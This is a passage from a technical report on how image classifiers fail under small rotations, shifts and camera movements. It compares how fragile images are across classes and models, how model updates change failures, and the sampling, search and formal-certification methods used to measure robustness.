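Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested the effect of training data more carefully. They took handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, rotated every training picture at random, and removed pictures until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had five. They measured how much a network's predicted probabilities changed when they rotated new pictures. The probabilities stayed fairly steady for the large classes but changed much more for the small ones.

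The networks seemed to learn to ignore rotation largely class by class, even though rotation works the same way for every character. Training on the rare classes more often helped but didn't close the gap. The pattern was the same when Zhou and colleagues gave every class the same number of original characters and varied only the number of rotated copies, so the shortage of rotated examples was the main cause. A hospital or factory with a few rare classes can expect more fragile images among them, even if average accuracy looks good.

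Training on altered pictures can also help most classes and harm others. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) found that random crops during training lowered accuracy for about 12% of ImageNet classes. "Cassette player" lost the most, at 22 percentage points. These classes had no obvious common feature, so it is hard to predict which ones will lose accuracy.

The pattern extends to pixel noise. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared 17 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist such noise. "Cat" was the least robust class in 76% of them. Networks with a better overall score tended to have a wider gap between their best and worst classes, so a higher average doesn't mean that the gap has narrowed.

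But class averages also hide most of what matters about individual images. The best evidence comes from *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which applied 18 artificial corruptions to each photograph and averaged the probability that a classifier gave to the correct class. The paper used this average to predict which correctly classified photographs would be misclassified when rephotographed from a screen or a print. Across 44 classifiers under mild conditions, the AUROC was about 0.85 for screens and 0.80 for prints.

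When Wei and colleagues instead gave each photograph the score of another photograph from the same class, the AUROC dropped to 0.55 and 0.58. Using the class average gave about 0.60. The class predicts failure only slightly better than chance, and nearly all the useful information is about the particular image. Class might matter more for rotations or shifts, which their corruptions did not include, or in datasets with fewer narrow classes than ImageNet.

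### Are the same images fragile for every model?

Zhong and colleagues report that neighbour accuracy differed by less than 0.2 between two networks for 60% of CIFAR-10 images, 76% of Fashion-MNIST images and 81% of SVHN images. They conclude that robustness seems to be an intrinsic property of the image. If fragility depended only on the image, a company could find its fragile images once and reuse the list for every model.

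The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The charts of these differences compare only VGG with ResNet. Zhong and colleagues also report high correlations between networks, but these compare how many images fall into each band of neighbour accuracy. Two networks could have the same number of images in every band even if the images themselves were different.

The percentages also aren't adjusted for chance agreement. Suppose 800 of 1,000 images score 1.0 for both models. The first model fails often on 100 of the remaining images, and the second fails often on the other 100. The models agree on 80% of the images, but no image is fragile for both.

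Images that are robust for both networks probably raise the agreement on SVHN in this way, because about two-thirds of its images are robust. They can't be the main explanation on Fashion-MNIST, where only about 29% of images were robust for VGG. At least 47% must therefore have been fragile for VGG and had a similar score for ResNet. Some of this similarity could still be chance, since many scores lay between 0.50 and 0.75, and any two scores in that range are close together. But it suggests that the two networks had many fragile images in common.

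*Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) uses a measure that does allow for chance agreement, though it studies errors on unaltered ImageNet photographs rather than fragility. If two networks are each right on 70% of images and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 49% of images and both wrong on 9%, so they will agree on 58%. Error consistency is the agreement above this chance level, divided by the maximum possible agreement above it. It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones.

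Error consistency was about 0.7 in their main experiment, which compared versions of a small ResNet that differed in design, training settings or random starting values. All 13 networks were right on 48.2% of the photographs and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. If the networks' errors had been unrelated, all 13 would have been right on less than 1%.

Meding and colleagues then compared 11 much more varied networks. They called 46.0% of the photographs "trivial" because at most one network got them wrong, and 11.5% "impossible" because at most one got them right. People shown one photograph of each kind could tell which was which 81% of the time, so the difficulty is partly visible in the photograph.

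Without these two groups of images, error consistency between many pairs of networks fell almost to zero. The drop is partly a result of the selection, which removes the images on which nearly all the networks agree. But it also means that we can infer little from high overall agreement about the remaining images, where the choice of model makes a difference.

The reason an image is difficult also seems to matter. *Not all Views are Created Equal* found that large general-purpose vision models mostly agreed on which viewpoints were "accidental" but differed more on which were unusual compared with what they had learned. That makes sense, because an accidental view lacks information for any model, while what counts as unusual depends on the training data.

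### Natural Jammers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, give the strongest evidence that models fail on different images. They compared models with ordinary training to models with training to resist pixel noise, which they call robust models. For one pair of ResNet-50 networks, the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs divided as follows:

| Ordinary model | Robust model | Photographs |
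| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 33,071 |
| Right | Wrong | 5,002 |
| Wrong | Right | 2,140 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9,787 |

The ordinary model was more accurate by 5.7 percentage points, but the two models disagreed on 14% of the photographs. Zhang and colleagues focus on the 2,140 photographs that only the robust model got right, which they call "jammed". They think that fine detail in these photographs misleads the ordinary model, and that the robust model is less sensitive to it.

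To test this, they filtered out the fine detail, and the ordinary model then classified 31.8% of the jammed photographs correctly. They also moved the fine detail from jammed photographs into other photographs, and the model gave those the same wrong label only 0.17% of the time. They conclude that the detail misleads the model only when it lines up with the rest of its own photograph.

The filtering result is less impressive than it looks because the ordinary model was wrong on every jammed photograph by definition, so any alteration that changes some of its answers can only raise its accuracy on them. The filter also made it wrong on about 15% of the photographs that both models had classified correctly. The failure to transfer fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler one, that fine detail rarely decides the label by itself.

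The findings on overlap don't depend on the theory. Zhang and colleagues measured overlap as the number of photographs in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two robust models of the same design, trained at different strengths, had jammed sets with an overlap of 0.40 to 0.47. Between designs, the overlap was typically below 0.15. Two sets of 2,000 photographs with an overlap of 0.15 share about 520. Random sets would share only 80 or so, but roughly three-quarters of the photographs in each set are still missing from the other.

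They also cropped a thin strip from the edges of each photograph, enlarged the rest to the original size and worked out the jammed set again:

| Crop | Jammed photographs | Overlap with the original set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,140 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 2,289 | 0.46 |
| 4% | 2,268 | 0.42 |
| 6% | 2,276 | 0.38 |
| 8% | 2,291 | 0.35 |

In a second run, they followed individual photographs. A 2% crop corrected 738 of the 2,140 original failures, about a third, but caused 873 new ones, raising the total by 6%. Zhang and colleagues saw similar turnover on six other datasets.

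### How both findings can be true

We should expect fragile images to produce this turnover, which Zhang and colleagues call a paradox. Model B from the start of this section has 400 fragile images with a neighbour accuracy of 0.5, and it gets about 200 of them wrong in any one view. If the outcomes in two views are unrelated, only about 100 images fail in both. The overlap is then 0.33, because about 100 images leave the set of failures and about 100 enter it, while the total number of failures and the set of fragile images stay the same.

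A list of failures therefore covers only one view and can change with the next, even if the same images remain fragile. Neighbour accuracy averages over many views, so it should be much more stable for a given model. The turnover in *Natural Jammers* is compatible with a fixed set of fragile images but doesn't prove there is one. Some of the turnover also comes from the robust model, since a photograph leaves the jammed set if the robust model starts to misclassify it.

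This doesn't explain the low overlap between designs, but the choice of images probably does. Zhong and colleagues scored every test image, including the many that are robust for all networks. A photograph counts as jammed only if one model gets it right and another gets it wrong, which excludes the easiest photographs and those that every model gets wrong. The remaining photographs, about 4% of ImageNet, come from the middle group on which Meding and colleagues also found little agreement.

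The two studies also used different models and data. Zhong and colleagues compared networks of fairly similar design on small images in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 classes and included transformers, whose jammed sets could overlap even less with those of convolutional networks.

Counting every error gives a much higher overlap, even between very different designs. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compared ten models that label each pixel of a hyperspectral image, which records many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph. Two models' errors overlapped by 0.47 on average, and by 0.54 among the four best models. All ten mislabelled the same 1,779 pixels, almost all from two classes. The task was unusual and the data were unaltered, so the overlap may be different for fragile photographs.

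No one seems to have measured neighbour accuracy for many current models on the same large set of photographs and counted how many images that are fragile for one model are also fragile for another. That would be the most useful comparison for a company. Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to assume that models share some fragile images, mainly those that are hard for an obvious reason, and that each model also has many of its own.

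### After a model update

Companies replace their models regularly, and a small gain in accuracy can hide a large change in which images fail. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of an old model with 90% accuracy and a new one with 91%. If the new model fixes some old errors and makes no new ones, only 1% of predictions change. If it fixes all the old errors, which are 10% of the images, and makes new ones on a different 9%, its accuracy is still 91%, but 19% of predictions change.

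Even retraining the same network can substantially change which photographs it gets wrong. Meding and colleagues found that error consistency was about 0.7 whether they changed the network's design or made only a minor change, such as allowing small random differences in how the hardware does its calculations. They had expected a new design to alter the errors more. For two networks that are each right about 70% of the time, an error consistency of 0.7 means that only one of them is right on roughly 13% of photographs.

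*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for an answer that goes from right to wrong after a model update. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that these flips can also affect images the old model classified with high confidence, although one would expect them mainly among images with a small margin.

Updates intended to make a model more robust have the same problem. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found that average accuracy and resistance to pixel attacks could both improve while the new model failed on some images that the old model had classified correctly, even under attack. The same probably happens with rotations and shifts, but the paper did not test them.

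A list of fragile images therefore applies to only one version of a model, and a company should measure neighbour accuracy again after each update, on a fresh sample of images as well as those on the old list. The old list, like any test suite made up only of past failures, can make a new model look better than it is. Its images were chosen because the old model did badly on them, so some will do better under almost any new model, and it leaves out images that have since become fragile. In *Natural Jammers*, someone who rechecked only the original 2,140 photographs after the 2% crop would have reported that the problem had shrunk by a third, when the number of jammed photographs had in fact gone up.

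## How is the robustness of a single classification measured?

A company that measures neighbour accuracy after every update needs to know how reliable each measurement is and how much computing it takes. The simplest method is to test random variants of the image. Researchers also search a grid of variations for a failure, look for the smallest variation that changes the label, or try to prove that no variation in a given range changes the label.

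These methods can rank the same two photographs in opposite orders. Suppose a model labels a cat and a truck correctly when they are upright. Within rotations of ±30°, it mislabels the cat only between 4.5° and 5.5° clockwise, and the truck at every angle beyond 10° in either direction:

| Measurement | Cat | Truck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbour accuracy within ±30° | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Correct at every angle tested in steps of 2°, within ±30° | Yes | No |
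| Smallest rotation that changes the label | 4.5° | 10° |
| Correct at every angle within ±8° | No | Yes |

The truck has much lower neighbour accuracy, but on a camera that never tilts by more than 8°, only the cat can go wrong.

### Random sampling

Let p be an image's neighbour accuracy over the whole range of variations, and p̂ the share of correct answers among n variants drawn independently at random. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often p̂ falls far from p. For any positive number s, the probability that p̂ exceeds p by at least t is no more than e^(−snt) times the average value of e^(sn(p̂ − p)). Each answer counts as 0 or 1, and for scores in that range the average is at most e^(ns²/8). The product of the two is smallest when s = 4t, which gives e^(−2nt²). The same limit applies to errors in the other direction, so

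P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

For a 95% interval, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for t:

t = √(ln 40 / 2n) ≈ 1.36 / √n

With 50 variants, t is 0.19. An image with 40 correct answers out of 50 therefore has a neighbour accuracy of 0.80 ± 0.19. This range, 0.61 to 0.99, is too wide to show whether the accuracy is above or below a cutoff of 0.75. Reducing the half-width to 0.05 takes about 740 variants, and reducing it to 0.01 takes more than 18,000. Hoeffding's interval is wide because it holds for every value of p. An exact calculation for 40 out of 50 gives a narrower interval, 0.66 to 0.90, but this still includes 0.75.

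Zhong and colleagues used 50 variants per image, so by Hoeffding's inequality any image with 28 to 47 correct answers could have a true neighbour accuracy on either side of the 0.75 cutoff. This uncertainty can seriously distort a list of fragile images. For Model A in the previous section, every image has a neighbour accuracy of exactly 0.80, yet a test with 50 random variants would put about 19% of them below 0.75 by chance. A second test would flag about as many images, but mostly different ones. Fifty variants are enough for images that the model nearly always or hardly ever gets right.

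Random sampling is also poor at finding rare failures. Fifty random rotations have a 43% chance of all missing the narrow band where the model mislabels the cat. Even if the model classifies all 50 correctly, that only rules out a failure rate above about 6%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 variants with no errors.

### Probabilistic robustness

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that a randomly changed image keeps the label predicted for the original, which this report calls consistency. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 229 trained models, instead uses the probability that the changed image gets its true label. For spatial variations, that would be neighbour accuracy. An image that keeps the same wrong label under every change scores 1 by the first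 definition and 0 by the second, so anyone comparing published figures should check which definition they use.

The simplest estimators test random changes and apply Hoeffding's inequality or a similar limit. An adaptive version lets the tester add variants until the interval no longer includes the cutoff. (The ordinary interval isn't valid for this, because someone who keeps checking has more chances to be misled by a lucky run.)

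Other estimators measure the probability of rare failures. In multi-level splitting, the program draws random changes, keeps the ones that bring the model closest to an error, generates similar ones, and repeats. If each round keeps the closest tenth, six rounds can find failures that occur once in a million changes, with far fewer than a million tests. A third group uses the network's internal calculations to calculate a bound on the probability of an error.

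Most of this work concerns pixel noise. Of the 15 entries in Zhao's table of estimators, 12 use pixel noise, one changes the characters in a text, and only two cover changes such as rotation and shift. Both use simple random sampling. *PRBench* also uses pixel noise, so a model's place in its ranking may not show how well the model classifies images from a tilted camera.

### Searching a grid

A rotation and a shift can be described with only three numbers, an angle and two distances, so a tester can try many combinations. Engstrom and colleagues tried 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, or 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 variants per image. Pixel noise, by contrast, can change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image separately. Even with two options per value, the number of combinations would have more than 900 digits.

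A failure on the grid is conclusive, because anyone can run the model on that variant again. If there are no failures, the result covers only the variants tested. The angles in this grid were 2° apart, so it would miss the band where the model mislabels the cat. For ImageNet, the positions were 12 pixels apart, but a shift of one pixel can change a label, so the worst-case accuracy of 31.4% that Engstrom and colleagues measured is probably too high. Testing every whole-pixel shift in the same range would take 49 × 49 × 31 = 74,431 variants per image. Adding parameters increases the number of variants even faster. A camera's position and direction take six numbers, and ten values for each would make a million variants.

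Gradient search, which keeps moving in whichever direction increases the network's error, usually takes less computation than a grid. It works well for pixel noise but poorly for rotations and shifts. After 200 steps of gradient search, the CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues tested still classified 62.7% of images correctly. Trying ten random variants of each image instead reduced accuracy to 20.1%, and the grid reduced it to 2.8%.

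Plots of the network's error against angle and position show many low peaks and, for handwritten digits, large flat areas. A search that only moves uphill stops at the first peak it reaches, even if the label is still correct there. With thousands of pixels to adjust, the search can usually find another way to increase the error, but with only three parameters it has few ways around a low peak.

### Testing every distinct rotation

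Infinitely many angles lie between −2° and 2°, but rotating a picture by them may produce only a finite number of different pictures. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, use this fact in a tool called VeriVis. They assume that the software moves each pixel to its rotated position and rounds that position to the nearest whole pixel. For example, the pixel one step to the right of the centre, at (1, 0), keeps the same rounded position until the rotation reaches 30°, when its height reaches 0.5 and rounds up to 1. It stays at (1, 1) up to 60°, then moves to (0, 1).

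VeriVis calculates every angle at which some pixel jumps to a new position. The picture can't change between two successive jumps, so testing one angle for each distinct picture covers the whole range. Pixels far from the centre jump sooner (after about 0.3° for one 100 pixels away), so larger pictures need many more tests. Covering rotations of up to 2° in either direction means testing up to 95,496 angles for a picture 224 pixels wide and up to 225,552 for one 299 pixels wide.

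Checking the VGG-19 network on one photograph took an average of 12 minutes on a laptop with a graphics card. At the same speed, checking 740 random variants would take about six seconds. Across ten photographs, ResNet-50 changed its label for an average of 9,758 of the rotated copies per photograph, none of which was tilted by more than 2°.

The guarantee depends on rounding positions. This gives objects jagged edges, so most software blends neighbouring pixels instead, and the picture then also changes between the angles that VeriVis tests. Pei and colleagues also report that an average of 31.7% of photographs passed, but this figure comes from four tests that need less computation, such as mirroring and smoothing, not from rotation.

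### The smallest change that flips the label

Another way to measure robustness is to find how much an image can change before the model classifies it differently. If the image can only rotate, the measure is an angle. If it can also shift, it is not obvious whether a 5° rotation is a bigger change than a three-pixel shift.

Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, solve this by measuring how much the picture changes along the way. Imagine a film in which the picture gradually turns and shifts into the variant. The distance d is the sum of the pixel differences between successive frames, along whichever route makes that sum smallest. Comparing only the first and last frames wouldn't work. Once a white bar on a black background has moved completely off its original position, moving it further no longer increases the difference. The score for an image I is

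Δ(I) = min d(original, variant) / ‖I‖

where the minimum covers all variants that receive a new label, and ‖I‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, which makes bright and dark pictures comparable.

Manitest lays a grid over the possible variations and tests the model at each point, in order of distance from the original, until the label changes. The score is the smallest tested change that alters the label, but a smaller one may exist between grid points. The steps were half a pixel for shifts and 9° for rotations, so it could easily miss the failures on the cat. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of parameters describing the variation.

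Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, in *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2018), replaced the grid with a gradient search called ManiFool. At each step it works out which change to the pixels would most reduce the lead of the current label over a rival. It then takes the nearest change that a small rotation, shift or change of size can produce. After doing this for the most likely rivals, it keeps the smallest variation that changed the label. They compared the two methods on 1,000 handwritten digits:

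| Variations allowed | Manitest score | Manitest time per image | ManiFool score | ManiFool time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shift | 1.54 | 2.7 s | 1.68 | 2.6 s |
| Shift and rotation | 1.33 | 23.9 s | 1.40 | 3.6 s |
| Shift and scaling | 1.32 | 34.6 s | 1.41 | 6.2 s |
| Shift, rotation and scaling | 1.25 | 29.5 s | 1.26 | 3.1 s |

ManiFool was much faster with three or four parameters, and its scores were only 1% to 9% higher, so it found slightly larger changes than necessary. It may do worse on photographs, because Engstrom and colleagues found more low peaks there than on digits. They therefore question how close ManiFool comes to the true minimum.

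Either method gives an upper limit on the smallest change that flips the label, since the search may have missed a smaller one. But neither measures how common failures are. The cat looks less robust than the truck because its first failure comes at 4.5°, although the model classifies it correctly at nearly every other angle. When Kanbak and colleagues scored seven ImageNet networks, the ranking by smallest change was similar but not identical to the ranking under random changes.

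### Certification

Formal certification tries to prove that the label stays correct at every angle in a range, including untested ones. The proof starts with how software rotates a picture. For each pixel of the new picture, the software calculates which point of the original belongs there. That point usually lies between four pixels, so the software uses bilinear interpolation, which averages their values and gives more weight to the nearer pixels. Along a single row, a point a quarter of the way from a black pixel (0) to a white one (1) gets the value 0.25.

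As the camera angle changes, each pixel takes its value from a different point in the original picture. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) plot one pixel of a road sign picture as the camera turns by 10°, and it goes from black to white to grey. Each pixel's value is therefore a function of the angle, usually with bends and corners that make it hard to reason about directly.

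Certification tools replace each of these functions with simpler upper and lower bounds. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) uses two constants for each pixel, its minimum and maximum over the range. Other tools use two straight lines, one above the function and one below.

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Super-DeepG that finds such lines in three steps. It calculates the pixel's value at a few angles and fits a line just below them. It then calculates the fastest rate at which the gap between the value and the line can change. Finally, it checks the gap at many closely spaced angles and lowers the line enough to keep it below the pixel's value between them too. If the gap can change by at most 0.3 per degree and the checks are 0.1° apart, no angle is more than 0.05° from a check, so lowering the line by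 an extra 0.015 is enough. The tool finds the line above the curve in the same way.

The bounds then pass through the network layer by layer. Suppose two pixels brighten together from 0.4 to 0.6 as the angle grows, and a neuron subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0. Constant bounds allow one pixel to be 0.4 while the other is 0.6, so the computed range is −0.2 to 0.2. Straight-line bounds avoid this because they depend on the angle, which is the same for both pixels.

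The last layer gives bounds on the logits. If the logit for "bird" is at least 2.2 at every angle and no other logit exceeds 1.9, the label can't change. This comparison resembles Kalita and Singh's margin test, but these bounds cover the whole range of angles.

### Why it scales badly

The bounds get looser at every layer. Many networks set negative values to zero, and when a neuron's input could be either positive or negative, the bounds have to allow for both. Exact methods avoid this by examining the two cases separately, but each such neuron can double the number of combinations to check.

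The usual remedy is to split the range into small pieces, where the curves are nearly straight, and certify each piece. Cohen and colleagues certified 86 of 100 handwritten digits for rotations of up to 30° using pieces of 6°, and 98 using pieces of 1°. But each extra piece adds computing time. DeepG, the older tool they built on, took about 40 minutes per CIFAR-10 picture for rotations of up to 10° in pieces of 1°. Super-DeepG took 7.6 seconds on a graphics processor, and both certified 65% of the pictures. On TinyImageNet, which has somewhat larger pictures and 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified only 18%, even for rotations of only up to 5°.

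Constant bounds take so little computation that a tool can use far more pieces. The method from *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* split the same 20° range into 100,000 pieces and, on a network trained to suit it, certified 63% of CIFAR-10 pictures in about a second each. On a network without that training, it certified at most 23%, however small the pieces.

Splitting also becomes impractical with several parameters. Dividing the angle and both directions of shift into 20 pieces each makes 8,000 combinations, and the tool has to certify every one.

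### Camera movement and the runway classifier

Most certification research covers flat changes to a finished picture. In May 2026, Durand and colleagues extended it to movements of the camera in three dimensions. They assume that the object is flat, like a road sign or a runway, and that nothing blocks the view. A single matrix, called a homography, then gives the position of every point in the new view:

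H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹

K describes the camera's lens and image centre, R is the camera's rotation, and t is its change of position. The vector n gives the direction the surface faces, and d is the surface's distance from the camera. If the camera only turns, t is zero and d drops out of the formula, so it also works for scenes that aren't flat. Once each pixel is expressed as a function of the camera's movement, bounds can be calculated as before.

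The method was applied to a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue a landing. Its developers had not trained it for robustness. The method certified 16% of test images for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°.

The 99% figure for a 1° rotation counts images that the method couldn't certify, not images whose answer would change. At a distance of one kilometre, moving the camera 10 cm sideways changes the direction to the runway by only about 0.006°. It would be surprising if this changed the answer for most of the 84% of images that the method couldn't certify. Much of the shortfall probably comes from loose bounds or limited computing time. Still, the result shows that nobody has yet proved this classifier reliable under ordinary camera movement, which matters if a regulator demands proof.

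### What an uncertified image means

An image may be uncertified because it has a real failure within the range, because it is robust but the bounds are too loose to prove it, or because the program ran out of time. The result depends partly on the method. Twelve of the digits that Cohen and colleagues tested went from uncertified to certified when the pieces became smaller, although the network, the pictures and the range stayed the same.

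*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports proofs and counterexamples separately. For one network and rotations of 10°, the method certified 48% of 50 digits and found no counterexamples, leaving 52% undecided. With looser bounds, it certified only 20%.

Even a reported counterexample needs checking. On a smaller network with rotations of 5°, the looser bounds gave 26% certified and 74% with a counterexample, while the tighter bounds gave 28% and 72%. If both runs used the same 50 digits, at least one digit went from "counterexample found" to "certified", and a digit can't be both. The supposed counterexample probably satisfied the looser bounds but was a picture that no rotation can produce. Running the network on the actual rotated picture would show whether the counterexample was real.

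For a test set, the share of images certified as correct is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, and the share classified correctly at every view tried in a grid search is an upper limit. When both are computed for the same model, the gap between them shows how uncertain its worst-case accuracy is.

### The choice of range

Durand and colleagues turned the camera sideways by up to a given angle and counted how many of 100 handwritten digits they could certify:

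| Largest angle | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits certified | 76 | 68 | 57 | 41 | 25 | 0 |

At least 51 digits therefore pass at 1° but not at 5°. Some of this drop occurs because the bounds get looser over a wider range, so the zero at 10° doesn't mean that every digit has a failure.

Widening the range can turn a worst-case pass into a failure, but never a failure into a pass. Neighbour accuracy can rise or fall as the range widens. For the cat, it falls from 1.00 within ±2° to 0.92 within ±6°, then rises to 0.98 within ±30° because the widest range adds many angles at which the model is right.

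Robustness depends on the direction of the camera's movement as well as its size. For rotations of up to 5°, Durand and colleagues certified 61% of the digits as robust when the camera rolled, 25% when it turned left or right, and 5% when it tilted up or down. A claim that a classifier is "robust to 5°" is therefore incomplete unless it names the axis of rotation.

### The choice of border

Durand and colleagues also tried five ways of filling the empty part of the frame on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. For sideways turns of up to 2.5°, they certified 34% with black borders and 42% with borders that mirrored the picture, so the filling alone changed the verdict for at least eight pictures. At 5°, the figures were 7% and 9%. Durand and colleagues think that stark borders make the picture less like the training images. Black borders may also loosen the bounds, because pixel values change abruptly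 at the edge.

Training can reduce this effect. Engstrom and colleagues found that a network trained with a random mix of black and mirrored borders did about as well on each kind as a network trained on that kind alone.

A tester who has the full camera frame can avoid having to fill in blank corners by rotating the frame before cropping out the network's input. A crop 224 pixels square needs an original area about 232 pixels wide for rotations up to 2°, and about 306 pixels wide for rotations up to 30°.

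## Can fragile images be recognised from the model's features or answers?

Measuring neighbour accuracy precisely requires hundreds of variants of each image and the true label, which a company running a model on new photographs doesn't have. Zhong and colleagues built two tools that try to flag fragile images without the label or hundreds of variants. DeepRobust-W (for "white-box") needs access to the inside of the network and uses the feature vector of the unaltered image. DeepRobust-B ("black-box") needs only the network's answers, which it compares across 15 variants of the image. Both did much better than random guessing. DeepRobust-B scored higher, but mostly because its 15 variants are a small sample of the ones used to measure neighbour accuracy.

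### Distance to class centres

DeepRobust-W relies on a pattern in the feature vectors. We can treat a vector of 500 numbers as a point in a space with 500 dimensions, where images of the same class tend to form a cluster. Zhong and colleagues took the median of each feature over all the images in a class and called the resulting point the class centre. For each image they then calculated a ratio:

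r = distance to the centre of the image's own class / distance to the nearest other class centre

If a bird image's feature vector is 3 units from the bird centre and 6 units from the nearest other centre, airplane, r is 0.5. A value near 1 means the image is about as close to another class as to its own, and a value above 1 means it is closer to the wrong class.

Fragile images had a higher average ratio than robust ones for all nine networks and at both cutoffs. These are five of the nine, with the averages for a cutoff of 0.50:

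| Dataset and network | r, fragile | r, robust | Effect size, cutoff 0.50 | Effect size, cutoff 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.92 | 0.61 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| SVHN, wider ResNet | 1.10 | 0.31 | 2.43 | 1.11 |
| SVHN, VGG | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.40 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.43 | 0.75 |

The effect size (Cohen's d) is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. If the ratios in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the effect sizes across all nine networks correspond to AUROCs of about 0.79 to 0.96 at the 0.50 cutoff, but only 0.61 to 0.78 at the 0.75 cutoff. The ratio picks out very fragile images fairly well and moderately fragile ones much less well.

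The ratio also can't be compared between networks. For VGG on CIFAR-10, nearly every image is almost as far from its own centre as from the nearest other centre, so a ratio of 0.98 is typical of a robust image. For ResNet, the same ratio would suggest a fragile image.

Some of the difference between the groups has little to do with rotation. An image's "own class" appears to be its true class, so an image that the network misclassifies even when upright will usually be closer to the wrong centre and have low neighbour accuracy. The average ratio of 1.10 for fragile SVHN images suggests that many were misclassified even when upright. A company can't calculate this ratio for a new photograph, because it doesn't know the true class. If it used the predicted class instead, a clear-cut mistake would have a low ratio and look safe.

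Zhong and colleagues conclude that most fragile images lie close to the boundaries between classes. That is plausible, but the ratio is only a rough measure of it, because a boundary need not run halfway between two centres. In most networks each logit is a weighted sum of the features, plus a constant. The boundary between "bird" and "airplane" is therefore the flat surface on which the two logits are equal, and an image's distance from it is

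(bird logit − airplane logit) / length of (bird weights − airplane weights)

The numerator is the margin if these are the two highest logits. It would be worth testing whether this distance separates fragile images better than r does, since it can be computed without class centres or true labels.

### Scattered answers

DeepRobust-B relies on a second pattern, that the variants of a fragile image tend to receive several different labels. Zhong and colleagues measured this neighbour diversity with the Simpson index, which ecologists use to describe how varied a population is. If p₁ is the share of an image's copies that receive the first label, p₂ the share that receive the second, and so on, then

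Simpson index = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

The index is the probability that two copies picked at random, with the same copy allowed twice, have the same label. For an image and four variants, if two of the five copies are labelled A and three B, the index is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If two are labelled A, two B and one C, it is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36. A lower index means more diverse labels. The bird that the network labelled as an airplane, a cat and a dog had an index of 0.36, and the bird it always labelled correctly had an index of 1.

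For each network, they then compared the images' ranking by index with their ranking by neighbour accuracy. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.85 and 0.98. They left out the many images that the network classified correctly in every variant. Including them would have raised the correlation further.

They take this as evidence that the network confuses fragile images with many different classes. But most of the correlation would appear even if every image had only one wrong label. Here are some invented images of a bird:

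| Labels given to the copies | Neighbour accuracy | Simpson index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% bird, 10% airplane | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 75% bird, 25% airplane | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 60% bird, 20% airplane, 20% cat | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 50% bird, 50% airplane | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% bird, 90% airplane | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 100% airplane | 0.00 | 1.00 |

As neighbour accuracy falls from 1 to 0.5, the index must fall too, whatever the wrong labels are. Showing that errors are spread across many labels would require calculating the index for the wrong answers alone. A more serious problem, shown in the last two rows, is that the index rises again once a single wrong label is the most common answer.

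### Training DeepRobust-W

Building DeepRobust-W takes four steps:

1. Make 50 variants of every training image, run the classifier on all of them and work out each image's neighbour accuracy.
2. Mark each image as fragile or robust, using a cutoff of 0.75 or 0.50.
3. Run the classifier on the unaltered image and save its feature vector.
4. Train a second, smaller network to predict the mark from the feature vector. (It had hidden layers of 1,500, 1,000 and 500 units.)

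The classifier already calculates the feature vector for each new photograph, so the only extra work is one run of the smaller network. This network never receives a rotated picture, so it can succeed only if the upright picture's features contain information about how the classifier would respond to a tilt.

The feature vector also determines the logits, so DeepRobust-W has all the information needed to compute confidence and margin. Zhong and colleagues did not train a version on the logits alone, which would have shown how much the feature vector adds beyond them.

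DeepRobust-W's use of the classifier's own training images is a weakness. Classifiers usually get nearly all of these right in their original form, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks got about 10% of the test images wrong. DeepRobust-W therefore probably had few examples of images that are fragile because the classifier misclassifies them even when they are unaltered. Images kept out of the classifier's training would have been better.

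The user can make DeepRobust-W more or less cautious by changing how often it trains on fragile images. An image with neighbour accuracy n has the weight

w = (1 + (100(1 − n))^m) / (1 + 100^m)

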